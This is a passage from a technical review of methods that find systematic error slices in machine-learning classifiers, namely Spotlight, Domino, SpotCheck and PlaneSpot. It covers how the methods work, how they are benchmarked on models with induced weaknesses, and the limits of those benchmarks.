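MovieLens is a set of 100,000 film ratings, which the model had to predict. One spotlight contained action and adventure films with middling ratings from prolific users, and another contained unpopular action films and comedies. D'Eon and colleagues describe a third as highly rated dramas reviewed by people with few reviews, but nine of the 13 ratings they print from it come from two users, so the pattern may be specific to them. GEORGE treated each star rating as a class, and its clusters mostly grouped ratings of the same value, such as one-star reviews of films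 the model predicted people would like.

Two further datasets gave ambiguous results. One of them, SQuAD, consists of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the model that answers them has a separate embedding for every word or word fragment. In 2021 the researchers joined these embeddings and compressed the result at random to 1,000 numbers, and the resulting spotlights looked much alike. In 2022 they used only the embedding of a marker at the start of each text. The spotlights then identified the articles on packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest average loss. A list of the highest-loss questions showed only civil disobedience. The researchers found little structure beyond these topics.

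In a set of 6,000 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or healthy, the researchers noticed spotlights of images with a letter "R" at the side and of images with very high contrast. Both kinds of image were also easy to spot among the highest-loss images. The researchers could not interpret the other spotlights because they had no training in radiology.

Some of these descriptions changed between the two versions of the paper. In the 2021 version, the second FairFace spotlight contained grey or discoloured pictures, two of the ImageNet spotlights contained cluttered counter tops, and one MovieLens spotlight contained almost only ratings of *Pulp Fiction*. The three Amazon groups stayed the same. The change in the weighting formula may explain some of the differences, but a single run does not give a definitive list of a model's weaknesses. D'Eon and colleagues released their code and the weights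 from their original runs, so others can examine those spotlights.

### Tests that do not depend on judgement

D'Eon and colleagues acknowledge that these readings are subjective, and they added a test with a known answer. They took 3,000 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes, such as dogs and trucks, each containing six narrower kinds with 50 pictures apiece. They then gave the 50 pictures of one kind, such as Chihuahuas, random broad-class labels. They did not change the model, but when measured against the new labels, it failed on that one coherent group.

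Over 600 runs, Spotlight's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, tended to be around 0.7. A region of 50 pictures would score 0.7 if it contained 35 pictures from a planted group of 50. The researchers chose the region's size by how well it predicted the model's errors, without using the planted group. A Gaussian mixture with 60 clusters sometimes did as well but often did much worse, and GEORGE scored lower still.

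The test was bound to be hard for GEORGE, which clusters each class separately. Random labels scatter the 50 pictures over ten classes, about five in each, and GEORGE cannot regroup them. D'Eon and colleagues report that its clusters had high recall and low precision, but they have probably swapped the two terms, because a cluster within one class could hold only about a tenth of the planted group.

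On the real datasets FairFace, ImageNet and MovieLens, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster from a Gaussian mixture. On the Amazon reviews, two much smaller clusters had a higher average loss than the spotlight. These results confirm that the optimisation finds regions of high loss, but not that the regions are coherent.

### Choosing the size by hand

No formula can determine whether a region is meaningful, so users have to set *S* by hand. D'Eon and colleagues tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest spotlights contained too few examples to show a pattern, and the largest included too many examples with low loss. The researchers settled on 2% for images and 5% for everything else.

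A poor choice of *S* can hide an error slice. If the slice makes up 1% of the data and *S* is 2%, at least half of the spotlight's weight must fall on other examples. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, measured the effect on 20 models they had trained to fail on particular kinds of synthetic image. Spotlight recovered 88% of the error slices with *S* at 1% or 2%, but only 49% at 0.5% and 48% at 4%. The 1% and 2% settings differed in which error slices they recovered, so a model with several weaknesses may have no single best *S*. A developer with a real model also has no list of known error slices for tuning *S*.

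### The shape of the region

A ball extends equally far in every direction, so if an error slice is long and thin, a ball will either miss some of its members or include many of their neighbours. In 2021, d'Eon and colleagues also tried ellipsoids, which can stretch, but these sometimes failed to find meaningful groups, particularly when the embeddings had many dimensions. For FairFace's 512-dimensional embeddings, setting the shape of an ellipsoid that can stretch and rotate freely takes 131,328 numbers, whereas a ball takes one. The researchers kept to balls but did not rule out that an expert could learn more from ellipsoids.

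Spotlight also needs errors to be concentrated in some region. On two small tabular datasets, one about adults' incomes and one about wine quality, shallow networks made errors scattered among correct predictions. Even when the settings allowed a small region, the spotlight gave appreciable weight to more than 20% of the examples.

### Naming what a spotlight found

Even a region with a very high error rate can be hard to describe. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) ran Spotlight on a vision transformer, a larger and more recent type of network, whose task was to recognise the faces in CelebA as people. The first spotlight contained 4,050 images with an error rate of 92%, compared with 5.6% overall. Spotlight does not produce descriptions of the regions it finds, and when the researchers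 inspected a sample of these images, they found it hard to say what combination of features set them apart.

CelebA's labels showed that the network's worst slices all involved hats. Gannamaneni and colleagues considered the spotlight's overlap with these slices to be quite low, at 0.31 to 0.32 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of images two groups share by the number in at least one of them. But this index can't be high when the groups differ greatly in size. One of the slices contained 9,795 people who wore a hat and were not bald, and an index of 0.31 means that it shared about 3,280 images with the spotlight. About four-fifths of the spotlight therefore showed people in hats, who make up only about 5% of the dataset. The search had found the weakness, but people looking at the pictures had not identified exactly what it was.

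The error rate inside a spotlight can also mislead, because the search selects for high loss. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is correct on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would make it look as if the model always fails on such pictures. Someone who thinks they have recognised the common property should therefore measure the error rate on newly collected examples that have it.

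### When the search finds nothing

Spotlight always returns a region, even for a model with no coherent error slice, because some part of the embedding space will have an above-average loss. A person has to judge whether the region is a coherent error slice. D'Eon and colleagues warn that the method can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that a model has none. The person may overlook the pattern, or the embedding may hide it.

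The Waterbirds dataset provides an example of a hidden error. If a network has learned to recognise backgrounds instead of birds, its embeddings will mostly reflect the background. The few waterbirds on land, which it misclassifies, will then lie among the many landbirds on land, which it classifies correctly. No ball can separate the two groups, so the more the network relies on the background, the harder it is for Spotlight to isolate the resulting errors.

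## Domino: clustering by content, label and prediction together

In the Waterbirds example, the label separates the waterbirds on land from the landbirds around them, which Spotlight's ball cannot do. The network classifies nearly every bird in that region as a landbird, so the ones labelled "waterbird" are its errors. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, uses this information by clustering examples by their content, their label and the model's prediction together. It then proposes a phrase to describe each cluster.

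### Embeddings learned from images and text

Domino takes its embeddings from a separate model, whereas GEORGE and Spotlight normally take theirs from the classifier under examination. For everyday photographs this model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Training moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Photographs that people would describe in similar words therefore tend to lie close together, even if the classifier treats them differently.

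When its embeddings come from another model, Domino needs only predictions from the classifier, so a developer can use it on a classifier available only through an online interface. But the embedding model must suit the data. CLIP is unlikely to represent X-rays well, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained two similar models on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. They trained another on 6,254 EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) and neurologists' notes. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), Wang, Adebayo and colleagues criticise Domino's dependence on a suitable embedding model, because a developer may be working in a field far from CLIP's training data or with another kind of input, such as audio.

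### The mixture model

Domino extends the Gaussian mixture model. Each bell-shaped cloud of embeddings is a slice, and it also has its own distribution over labels and its own distribution over predictions. The method looks for the slices that maximise the log-likelihood

Σᵢ ln Σⱼ P(*j*) × P(*z*ᵢ | *j*) × P(*y*ᵢ | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)^γ,

where *i* runs over the examples and *j* over the slices. P(*j*) is the share of the data in slice *j*, *z*ᵢ is the example's embedding, *y*ᵢ its label and *ŷ*ᵢ the model's prediction. The fitting alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that each example belongs to each slice, and then re-estimates every slice's centre, widths and two distributions from the examples, weighted by those probabilities. In a test by Yu and colleagues, this took 26 seconds for 16,811 photographs, while Spotlight took 93.

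The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to content. At γ = 0 they drop out, and what remains is an ordinary Gaussian mixture. To see the effect of a high value, suppose that a model detects neckties and wrongly reports one in a photograph of a man with glasses and an open collar. Slice A consists mostly of men who do wear ties, and whom the model classifies correctly. Slice B, of the same size, consists mostly of false alarms. The man looks more like those in slice A, and his embedding is 1,000 times as probable there. However, only 5% of the examples in A have the label "no tie", compared with 95% in B. The model predicts "tie" equally often in both, so the prediction terms cancel. The odds that he belongs to A are then

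1,000 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)^γ.

With γ = 1, the odds are 53 to 1 in favour of A, and Domino groups the photograph with the correctly classified men it resembles. With γ = 10, they are about 6 billion to 1 in favour of B, and Domino groups it with the other false alarms. The odds are even at a γ of about 2.3.

Embeddings can easily produce factors larger than 1,000. Domino first compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers, and if the photograph fitted A 6% better on each of them, the combined factor would exceed 1,700. This helps to explain why Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. They advise lowering it when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the model does not do badly on them. Wang and colleagues call this trade-off hard to tune. The Domino software has separate weights for labels and predictions, and both default to 1, so the default method is rather different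 from the one in the paper.

Spotlight uses the loss, which doesn't show what type of error the model made. If a model gives a 90% probability that someone is wearing a tie when they aren't, the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If it gives a 10% probability when they are wearing one, the loss is also 2.3. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried adding each example's loss to its embedding before clustering, but this often failed to find the error slices, probably because the embedding's other numbers outweighed the loss.

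The result of the fit also depends on its starting point. Starting from clusters of embeddings produced slices that mixed false alarms with correct detections, so Domino starts from the *confusion matrix*, the table that sorts examples by label and prediction. With two classes, its four cells are correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Domino fits 25 slices by default and initially assigns at least six to each cell.

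The model will handle many of the 25 groups well, so Domino returns only those with the largest gap between the distributions of predictions and labels, measured as the sum of |P(*ŷ* = *c*) − P(*y* = *c*)| over the classes *c*. For two classes, this sum is twice the difference between the shares of false alarms and misses. A slice with 30% false alarms and no misses scores 0.6, but one with 30% of each scores 0, even though the model is wrong on 60% of it. The rule therefore works only if each slice contains mainly one type of error.

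### Putting a name to a slice

To name a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then compares the result with a list of candidate phrases, each of which has an embedding *t* from CLIP's text network. A phrase's score is

*t* · (slice average − class average),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The phrase with the highest score becomes the name. Without the subtraction, "car" would be a good name for every slice of cars. With it, the score favours whatever sets these cars apart from other cars.

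Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) found in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* that CLIP places images and text in separate regions of its embedding space. All its embeddings have length 1, and an image and its own caption lie about 1.18 apart, at an angle of about 72 degrees. This does little harm to the comparison here because the offset between images and text is nearly the same from class to class. Subtracting one image average from another removes whatever all images share, and whatever all phrases share adds the same amount to every score.

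Domino names a slice using a list of phrases, so it cannot name the slice correctly if the common property is missing from the list. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the list by putting each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia into the phrase "a photo of …". For CelebA, they wrote thirty templates about people, had a language model fill in the blanks and kept the 10,000 most plausible of 100,000 results. They took the medical phrases from doctors' reports.

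*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, a walkthrough by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, examines how well a standard ImageNet classifier recognises cars. The classifier had an AUC of 0.998 and made 155 errors on 50,000 images. The names given to one slice suggested that it misses photographs taken from inside a car, and the images confirmed this. Other slices contained racing cars, vintage trucks, police vehicles and cars driving off-road. The walkthrough also shows a slice whose images seem to have nothing in common.

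### Building models with known weaknesses

Examples like these cannot show how often a method overlooks an error slice, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore trained models to have particular weaknesses. They altered the training data so that a model would probably do badly on a chosen group, and kept the model if its accuracy was at least 10 points lower there. Such a group is an *induced slice*, and it serves as the *ground-truth slice* against which they scored each method's output. The collection has 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one induced slice:

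| Type of slice | How the researchers create it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Reduce one subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlation | Select examples so that the label has a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another attribute | 706 |
| Noisy label | Give wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of one subclass | 327 |

Of these settings, 984 use photographs from CelebA or ImageNet, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use EEGs. The three types are based on a survey of failures that earlier studies found in real models. Each type is defined by how the researchers produced the error, which a developer with an unexplained error slice does not know.

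A correlation slice takes the most arithmetic. Suppose that the researchers want 30,000 photographs in which half of the people wear ties, half wear glasses and the correlation between the two is 0.8. The number of people with both must be

30,000 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 13,500,

where the first product is what chance alone would give and the second is the correlation times the two standard deviations. That leaves 1,500 people with only a tie, 1,500 with only glasses and 13,500 with neither. A network can learn to detect ties largely by looking for glasses, and it will then fail on the two groups of 1,500.

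The walkthrough trains such a detector on CelebA, with a correlation of 0.8. The detector correctly rejected 99.1% of all people without a tie, but reportedly only 51.9% of those who wore glasses. The published code computes the second figure as the share the detector got wrong, which would make the share it got right 48.1%, but the detector failed on about half of them either way.

A trained model may also have weaknesses that nobody planned. To rule these out, Eyuboglu and colleagues added settings with simulated models, whose predictions are drawn at random. For photographs, a simulated model is right 40% of the time inside the chosen slice and 75% outside it. Since the errors outside are random, there is probably no second error slice to find. However, a simulated model has no internal features, so it can't be used to test methods that depend on them.

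The researchers published part of the collection as *dcbench*, and most later comparisons rely on it. According to its documentation page, *Tasks*, each problem comes with the trained model, its predictions and internal features, CLIP embeddings of the images and the true slice labels for the test set. Domino's developers announced 984 models in a Stanford AI Lab article, *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, but Yu and colleagues counted 886 settings in the public repository, all using photographs: 520 with correlation slices, 118 with rare slices and 248 with noisy labels.

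### Scoring by precision-at-10

A method searches for slices in the validation data, and the researchers then apply its slicing functions to separate test data. *Precision-at-k* is the share of a discovered slice's *k* top-ranked examples that belong to the ground-truth slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues set *k* to 10. In the necktie example, all ten top-ranked people wore glasses and no tie, so Domino's precision-at-10 was 100%.

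When a method returns several slices, only the best match counts. This is lenient, because a developer would have to read all the slices without knowing which one is right. Ten examples also show little about the rest of a slice, so *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) also reports what share of the whole discovered slice belonged to the ground-truth slice. For an ordinary network on Waterbirds, Domino's precision-at-10 was 53%, but the share for the whole slice was 5%. Birds on the wrong background made up about 5% of that data, split between two ground-truth slices, so examples from the matching ground-truth slice were only about twice as common in the discovered slices as in a random sample. On CelebA the two figures were much closer, at 61% and 49%.

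### What the benchmark found

Domino found 36% of the ground-truth slices in the 1,235 settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A slice counts as found if a discovered slice matches it with precision above a set threshold.

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how much the embeddings contribute by changing them while keeping the same mixture model. For trained models on photographs, CLIP did no better than BiT, the general image network that had helped GEORGE on CelebA. Both gave a precision-at-10 nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own features, which earlier methods usually used. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices. A network that uses glasses to detect ties must represent glasses in its features, but it has no such reason to represent what distinguishes a rare or mislabelled subclass. Results were similar on X-rays, where the classifier's features did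 worst on rare and noisy-label slices and were competitive on correlation slices.

The advantage of training on text appears mainly with simulated models. For photographs, CLIP's precision-at-10 was 57% with simulated models, about 9 points above BiT, but the two tied with trained models. For X-rays, the better of the two specialised models reached 76.5%, compared with 69.5% for BiT. For EEGs, the model trained with text scored 69.7%, compared with 53.2% for an ordinary seizure classifier's features, and the text also helped with trained models. The Stanford AI Lab article reports an advantage of 9 points or more for image-and-text embeddings but doesn't mention the tie between CLIP and BiT. For a developer with a real photograph classifier, the stronger reason to use CLIP is that it can supply names for the slices.

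The researchers also compared clustering algorithms on the same embeddings. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model had a mean precision-at-10 of 63.9%, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. On correlation slices, it did worse than a baseline that returns the cells of the confusion matrix without any clustering.

The tie detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it raises a false alarm for half of the 1,500 people with only glasses and for 1% of the 13,500 with neither. That makes 750 false alarms with glasses and 135 without. About 85% of a random sample of the false alarms would then be people with glasses, so a method could score very well without using the content of the photographs. Inducing a strong correlation makes one type of error nearly coincide with the slice, and finer clustering can only split that group up. Correlation slices also make up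 57% of the settings, so the headline figure of 36% depends heavily on the type of slice for which Domino's clustering is least useful.

The induced correlations go no higher than 0.8, but some datasets have stronger ones. If two equally common classes each appear with their usual background 95% of the time, the correlation is 0.9. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, report that Domino does not work well under severe correlations. They train a network under a heavy penalty on large weights, so that it relies on the spurious feature as much as possible. They then fit a separate mixture for each class, using that network's outputs alongside CLIP embeddings. Across Waterbirds, CelebA and a third dataset, this improved precision-at-10 by up to 35 points over earlier methods.

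Later papers also report different scores for Domino itself. These are its precision-at-10 figures for photographs, in per cent:

| Source | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Yu and colleagues | 52.5 | 36.2 | 51.7 |

Rare slices are the hardest type in one paper and the easiest in the other. This may be partly because Yu and colleagues scored only the slice on which each model did worst. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing methods.

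### How good are the names?

For photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase, out of thousands, was the exact name of the ground-truth slice or a synonym in 34.7% of the settings with rare slices, 41.0% with correlations and 39.0% with noisy labels. A correct name was among the top ten phrases in 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7% of these settings, respectively. These are good results given so many candidates, but each slice has a one- or two-word name by construction.

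A harder test of a name is whether the classifier often fails on new pictures that fit it, such as other pictures of "a woman holding a broom". *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) ran this test on Domino with two ImageNet classifiers and six classes, including bananas and brooms. One version of Domino filled in templates to produce names, as before, and the other used an image-captioning model. With templates, 61.6% of the names were nonsensical (for example, "a photo of setup by banana") or did not mention the class, compared with 33.3% with captions. For each remaining name, the researchers collected 50 new matching pictures from the web.

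The stronger classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on 8.6% of the new pictures for the template names and 7.3% for the captions. It failed on just 1.3% of ordinary web pictures of the same six classes, marked in the same way, so Domino's names did point to harder pictures. The paper describes the 8.6% and 7.3% rates as close to the baseline. This is fair if the baseline is the 11.5% failure rate on ImageNet's own validation images, but that rate reflects a stricter marking scheme, in which naming a different object in the picture counts as an error. For the weaker ResNet-50, the rates were 20.4% and 25.5%, against 15.7% for ordinary pictures. Topics that people had refined by looking at failures, with the help of software, had failure rates of 28.5% and 56.9%.

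Konforti and colleagues object that the names come from CLIP and not from the classifier that made the errors. CLIP may have its own social biases, a risk that Eyuboglu and colleagues also acknowledge. In one of Konforti and colleagues' examples, a classifier mistook a group of women for men, and Domino's naming step offered "man" as a description. This may be because Domino subtracts the average for women from the average for the slice. If CLIP places these women closer to men than it places most women, the difference points towards "man". The word would then describe how the group differs from its class, but a reader would naturally take it as a description of the people in the pictures. Neither precision-at-10 nor a count of matching names can measure whether people draw correct conclusions from Domino's slices.

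### Real error slices that earn no credit

Precision-at-10 compares a discovered slice only with annotated slices. Suppose a tie detector also fails on dark photographs. A method that returns those photographs has found a genuine error slice, but it scores zero if the dataset has no label for lighting. Yu and colleagues object to the benchmark for this reason, since annotations are expensive and cover only the patterns that somebody thought to record. Konforti and colleagues have the same difficulty with slices that match no known group, and judge them only by inspection.

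For some of the 64% of slices that Domino missed, it may therefore have found real but unlabelled weaknesses instead. Domino often did better on the simulated models, which have no such weaknesses, and this fits the explanation. However, the simulated models also tend to have a larger accuracy gap between the slice and the rest of the data, which makes the slice easier to find, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributes.

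The annotations can also be wrong in the other direction. Many of the public settings have more than one predefined slice, and Yu and colleagues found that the model does better on a number of these slices than it does overall. A method that correctly ignored such a slice would lose points, so they score only the worst slice in each setting.

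## SpotCheck and PlaneSpot: testing the methods on models with known errors

Counting a method's false discoveries requires a complete list of the model's error slices, because a group that matches no known slice may still be a real weakness. Plumb and colleagues consider such a list impractical for a model trained on photographs, since someone would have to check every property that a set of photographs could share. Their 2022 paper, revised in 2023, presents SpotCheck, which avoids the problem by generating both the images and the errors.

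Planting known errors in real images does not ensure that they are the model's only errors. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) added two simulated artifacts to medical images. Its method found groups that captured the resulting performance gaps, but also one that matched none of the planted groups. Something else in the images may have caused the model to perform differently on that group.

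### Images of shapes with a known rule

A SpotCheck image has a white or grey background, either plain or speckled, and may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text. Each object is normal-sized or small, blue or orange, and solid or striped. In any one dataset, six to eight of these features vary, each taking one of two values with equal probability, and the rest stay fixed. A ResNet-18 learns to predict whether an image contains a square.

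Each error slice is the set of images that share a combination of five to seven feature values, for example a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. In the training data, images in the error slices have the wrong label and all other images have the right one, so the network learns to give wrong answers only for images in the slices. Plumb and colleagues checked that each network was about 99% accurate outside its error slices and almost always wrong inside them, which rules out any other important error slice.

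The slices also need an unambiguous description. Suppose a network fails on all images with a circle, and on images with text but no circle. One could equally describe the same errors as all images with text, plus images with a circle but no text. A method that returned the second pair of groups would find every error but neither of the original slices. SpotCheck prevents this by requiring any two slices in a model to differ in the values of at least two features that both definitions use.

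### Precision, recall and the two rates

As with GEORGE's clusters, a discovered slice's precision is the share of its images that lie in a given induced slice. If this reaches a threshold, which was 80% for the shapes, the discovered slice belongs to the induced one. Recall is different here because several discovered slices can count together: it is the share of the induced slice's images that appear in at least one discovered slice belonging to it. If this also reaches 80%, the method has covered the induced slice. Two rates follow:

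discovery rate = induced slices covered ÷ all induced slices

false discovery rate = discovered slices that belong to no induced slice ÷ all discovered slices

Suppose an induced slice consists of 100 images with a square and a circle. A method returns two separate groups of 50 images, one with mostly blue circles and the other with mostly orange circles. The first contains 45 images from the induced slice and the second contains 42. Their precisions are 90% and 84%, high enough for both groups to count as belonging to the slice. Neither group covers the slice alone, but together they contain 87 of its 100 images, which is enough for it to count as discovered. If the model has one other induced slice and the method misses it, the discovery rate is 50%. If the method also returns a third group that belongs to neither slice, the false discovery rate is one in three.

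Recall matters because a person may draw too narrow a conclusion from a precise slice. Plumb and colleagues point to an example in the *Domino* paper, where the ground-truth slice was people wearing glasses but the images returned showed men wearing glasses. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model treats men and women differently, yet those images would get a perfect precision-at-10 score. Counting several discovered slices together, however, assumes that the reader will notice what they have in common.

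Most other papers leave out recall. Zhang's team does so because discovered slices may split or merge the ground-truth ones, which makes recall depend on how the two sets are matched. But Konforti and colleagues count only the best match when they score precision. Under that rule, a method that broke a large slice into many small, pure pieces could get perfect precision even if no single piece showed how far the problem extends.

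SpotCheck's false discovery rate is more lenient than its formula suggests. Plumb and colleagues calculate it over only the top-ranked slices they need for the discovery rate, so useless slices further down a method's list do not count. They also leave out every model on which a method found nothing.

### How PlaneSpot works

Plumb and colleagues also introduced PlaneSpot, a method that looks for error slices in one class at a time. It reduces the classifier's penultimate-layer features for each image in the class to a point on a plane. To do this, it uses scvis, an algorithm from biology that helps identify cell types. Finding a rare cell type is a similar problem because it also involves picking out a small group of points in many dimensions.

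PlaneSpot rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and appends a third number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight *w*. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to these points. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters, determines the number of clusters. Finally, PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by

error rate × number of errors.

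A cluster of 50 images with 40 errors scores 0.8 × 40 = 32, while a cluster of 300 images with 60 errors scores 0.2 × 60 = 12. The first cluster ranks higher even though it contains fewer errors.

GEORGE also reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions before it clusters them, but the number varies by dataset. On 50 SpotCheck models, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 85% with two dimensions and 86% with four, but 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen. The rate also depended on the reduction method. With two dimensions, it was 70% for principal component analysis, which can only project the points onto a flat plane, and 86% for t-SNE, which, like scvis, is designed to keep neighbouring points together.

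The confidence term has a large effect even at a small weight. In tests on 20 other models, the discovery rate was 57% with *w* at 0 and 95% with *w* at 0.025, a setting at which the confidence varies over only a fortieth of the range of the coordinates. This is probably because networks trained on deliberately wrong labels are confidently wrong inside the slice and confidently right outside it. The confidence then hardly varies within each group, so even a small gap between the groups stands out.

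### Results on shapes and photographs

The main test used 100 SpotCheck models with one to three error slices each. Plumb and colleagues tested Domino, Spotlight, PlaneSpot and Barlow, a 2021 method that fits a decision tree to the features of a separate network trained to resist small changes to its input. Each method received test images with squares and could return up to ten slices.

They then repeated the experiment with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for the objects in them. The networks had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. Some induced slices were broad, such as all zebras, and others were narrow, such as elephants with people or bicycles without a backpack. Because a network trained on real photographs does not always learn the intended errors, the researchers kept only 65 of 90 models. They lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.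 A smaller experiment used photographs of birds and other animals from OpenImages, with thresholds of 50% for precision and 30% for recall. The results, in per cent, were:

| Method | Shapes: discovery rate | Shapes: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43 | 3 | 9 | 39 |
| Domino | 64 | 7 | 38 | 57 |
| Spotlight | 79 | 9 | 14 | 56 |
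| PlaneSpot | 88 | 2 | 48 | 61 |

There are no false discovery rates for the photographs, because those networks may have weaknesses that nobody planted. PlaneSpot came first each time, but its lead over Domino was 10 points on COCO, where each figure had a standard error of 5 points, and only 4 points on OpenImages. In a later run of SpotCheck with fewer features, Wang and colleagues found 91% of the slices with their own method, InfEmbed, and 85% with PlaneSpot. InfEmbed's false discovery rate was higher, at 15% against PlaneSpot's 7%.

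Every method did much worse on COCO than on the shapes, even with easier thresholds, partly because the COCO slices were weaker. The shape networks failed on almost every image in an error slice, whereas Plumb and colleagues kept a COCO network if its detection rate was at least 20 percentage points lower inside the slice than outside. If a network detects 90% of other animals and 65% of zebras, for example, only 35% of the zebra photographs are errors. A method that returned exactly those errors would have a recall of 35% and fail the test. To pass, it would also have to return zebras that the network had detected.

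Some of the intended slices may also be too broad. If the network fails only on distant zebras, its average performance on all zebras drops, and the researchers would record "zebras" as the error slice. A method that correctly returned only the distant ones could then lose points for low recall. A method could also lose points for listing natural weaknesses ahead of the induced ones.

The drop from 88% to 48% therefore combines the effects of several changes, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Plumb and colleagues warn against treating a SpotCheck discovery rate as a forecast of the rate on real photographs. They rely on it more to find what makes slices easy or hard to discover.

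The ranking of the methods also changed, with Spotlight beating Domino on the shapes but clearly losing to it on COCO. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's own features instead of CLIP embeddings, its discovery rate on the shapes rose from 64% to 80%, about the same as Spotlight's. CLIP learned mostly from photographs on the web and may not represent coloured squares well. The choice of features accounts for Domino's low score on the shapes but not for Spotlight's on COCO, since PlaneSpot uses the same features as Spotlight and did far better there. One possible cause is Spotlight's minimum slice size, which Plumb and colleagues chose on synthetic images and did not adapt to COCO.

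### What makes an error slice hard to find

On the shapes, every method's discovery rate fell as the number of error slices in the model rose from one to three, and the false discovery rate rose. Most earlier tests had used one slice per model, which may have made the methods look better than they are. Real models can have far more than three. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reports about 500 distinct error slices for CLIP as an image classifier, although it counts combinations of attributes, many of which may reflect the same weakness. FACTS (Yenamandra et al., 2023), a later method, does not allow for this complexity either, since it assumes that no example contains more than one spurious attribute.

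Every method except Spotlight also had more trouble finding narrow slices. Each feature added to a slice's definition halves the number of images that fit. If the presence of a square is one of the features, a five-feature slice contains about 6.3% of the images with squares, and a seven-feature slice contains about 1.6%.

This arithmetic may explain why Spotlight found far fewer slices with a minimum size of 0.5% or 4% than with 1% or 2%. At 4%, a spotlight is larger than a six-feature slice, which contains 3.1% of the images, so the spotlight's precision for that slice cannot exceed about 78%. At 0.5%, ten spotlights close to the minimum size together contain 5% of the images, just enough to cover one five-feature slice.

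In a simple comparison on COCO, the number of slices would have been confounded with their breadth, because the networks learned narrow slices less reliably. Of the slices they learned, 54% were narrow in models with one intended slice, but only 40% in models with three. To separate the two effects, Plumb and colleagues trained more models, varying the number of slices among broad ones only and the breadth among single slices only. Both effects remained. Domino did better than PlaneSpot on models with a single broad slice, but PlaneSpot did better when there were several.

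All the methods did worse on slices defined partly by whether the square was above or below the middle of the image. The classifier must represent this position somewhere, because it classifies images correctly on one side of the middle and wrongly on the other. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own representations, were less sensitive to the type of feature defining a slice than Barlow and Domino, which use another network's.

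A developer has little control over any of this except through a method's settings, which are hard to choose well. In Domino, γ sets the weight given to labels and predictions. Domino's discovery rate was 48% with γ at 5, 72% at 10 and 60% at 20. Barlow's rose from 7% to 48% as the maximum depth of its decision tree increased. As with Spotlight's minimum size, Plumb and colleagues could choose the best values only because they knew the models' error slices.

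### Two slices merged into one

To find out why the methods failed, Plumb and colleagues looked at the induced slices that each one had not covered and traced what had happened to the images in them. These are the average shares, in per cent:

| Method | Not returned | In a discovered slice that belongs to the induced one | In a slice that merges several induced ones | In a slice with too many unrelated images |
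|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 2 | 15 | 39 | 44 |
| Spotlight | 13 | 46 | 33 | 4 |
| Domino | 0 | 38 | 36 | 24 |
| PlaneSpot | 0 | 0 | 57 | 42 |

Merging accounts for at least a third of the images for every method, and for more than half with PlaneSpot. Suppose a model has two induced error slices of 60 images each, and a method returns all 120 images as one slice. The precision is 50% for each induced slice, below the 80% threshold, so the method covers neither. The merged slice also counts as a false discovery, although the model gets nearly every image in it wrong. With the COCO threshold of 50%, the merged slice would belong to both induced slices and cover them.

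A merged slice is still a problem for a developer, who may conclude that its two kinds of image have nothing in common or may notice only one of them. Plumb and colleagues cite other studies in which correcting one weakness made a model worse on others, so an unnoticed weakness may get worse.

SpotCheck's rules may make merging more likely. Any two slices in a model must use at least two of the same features, so when a model has three error slices, they have to be fairly similar. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that larger sets of slices are less varied.

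However, the features usually held enough information to separate the slices. The researchers examined PlaneSpot's plane for the ten models with the most severe merging, and in eight of them they could easily see the induced slices as separate groups. The clustering therefore caused the merging. The criterion that sets the number of clusters may contribute, since it can result in one wide cluster instead of two small neighbouring ones.

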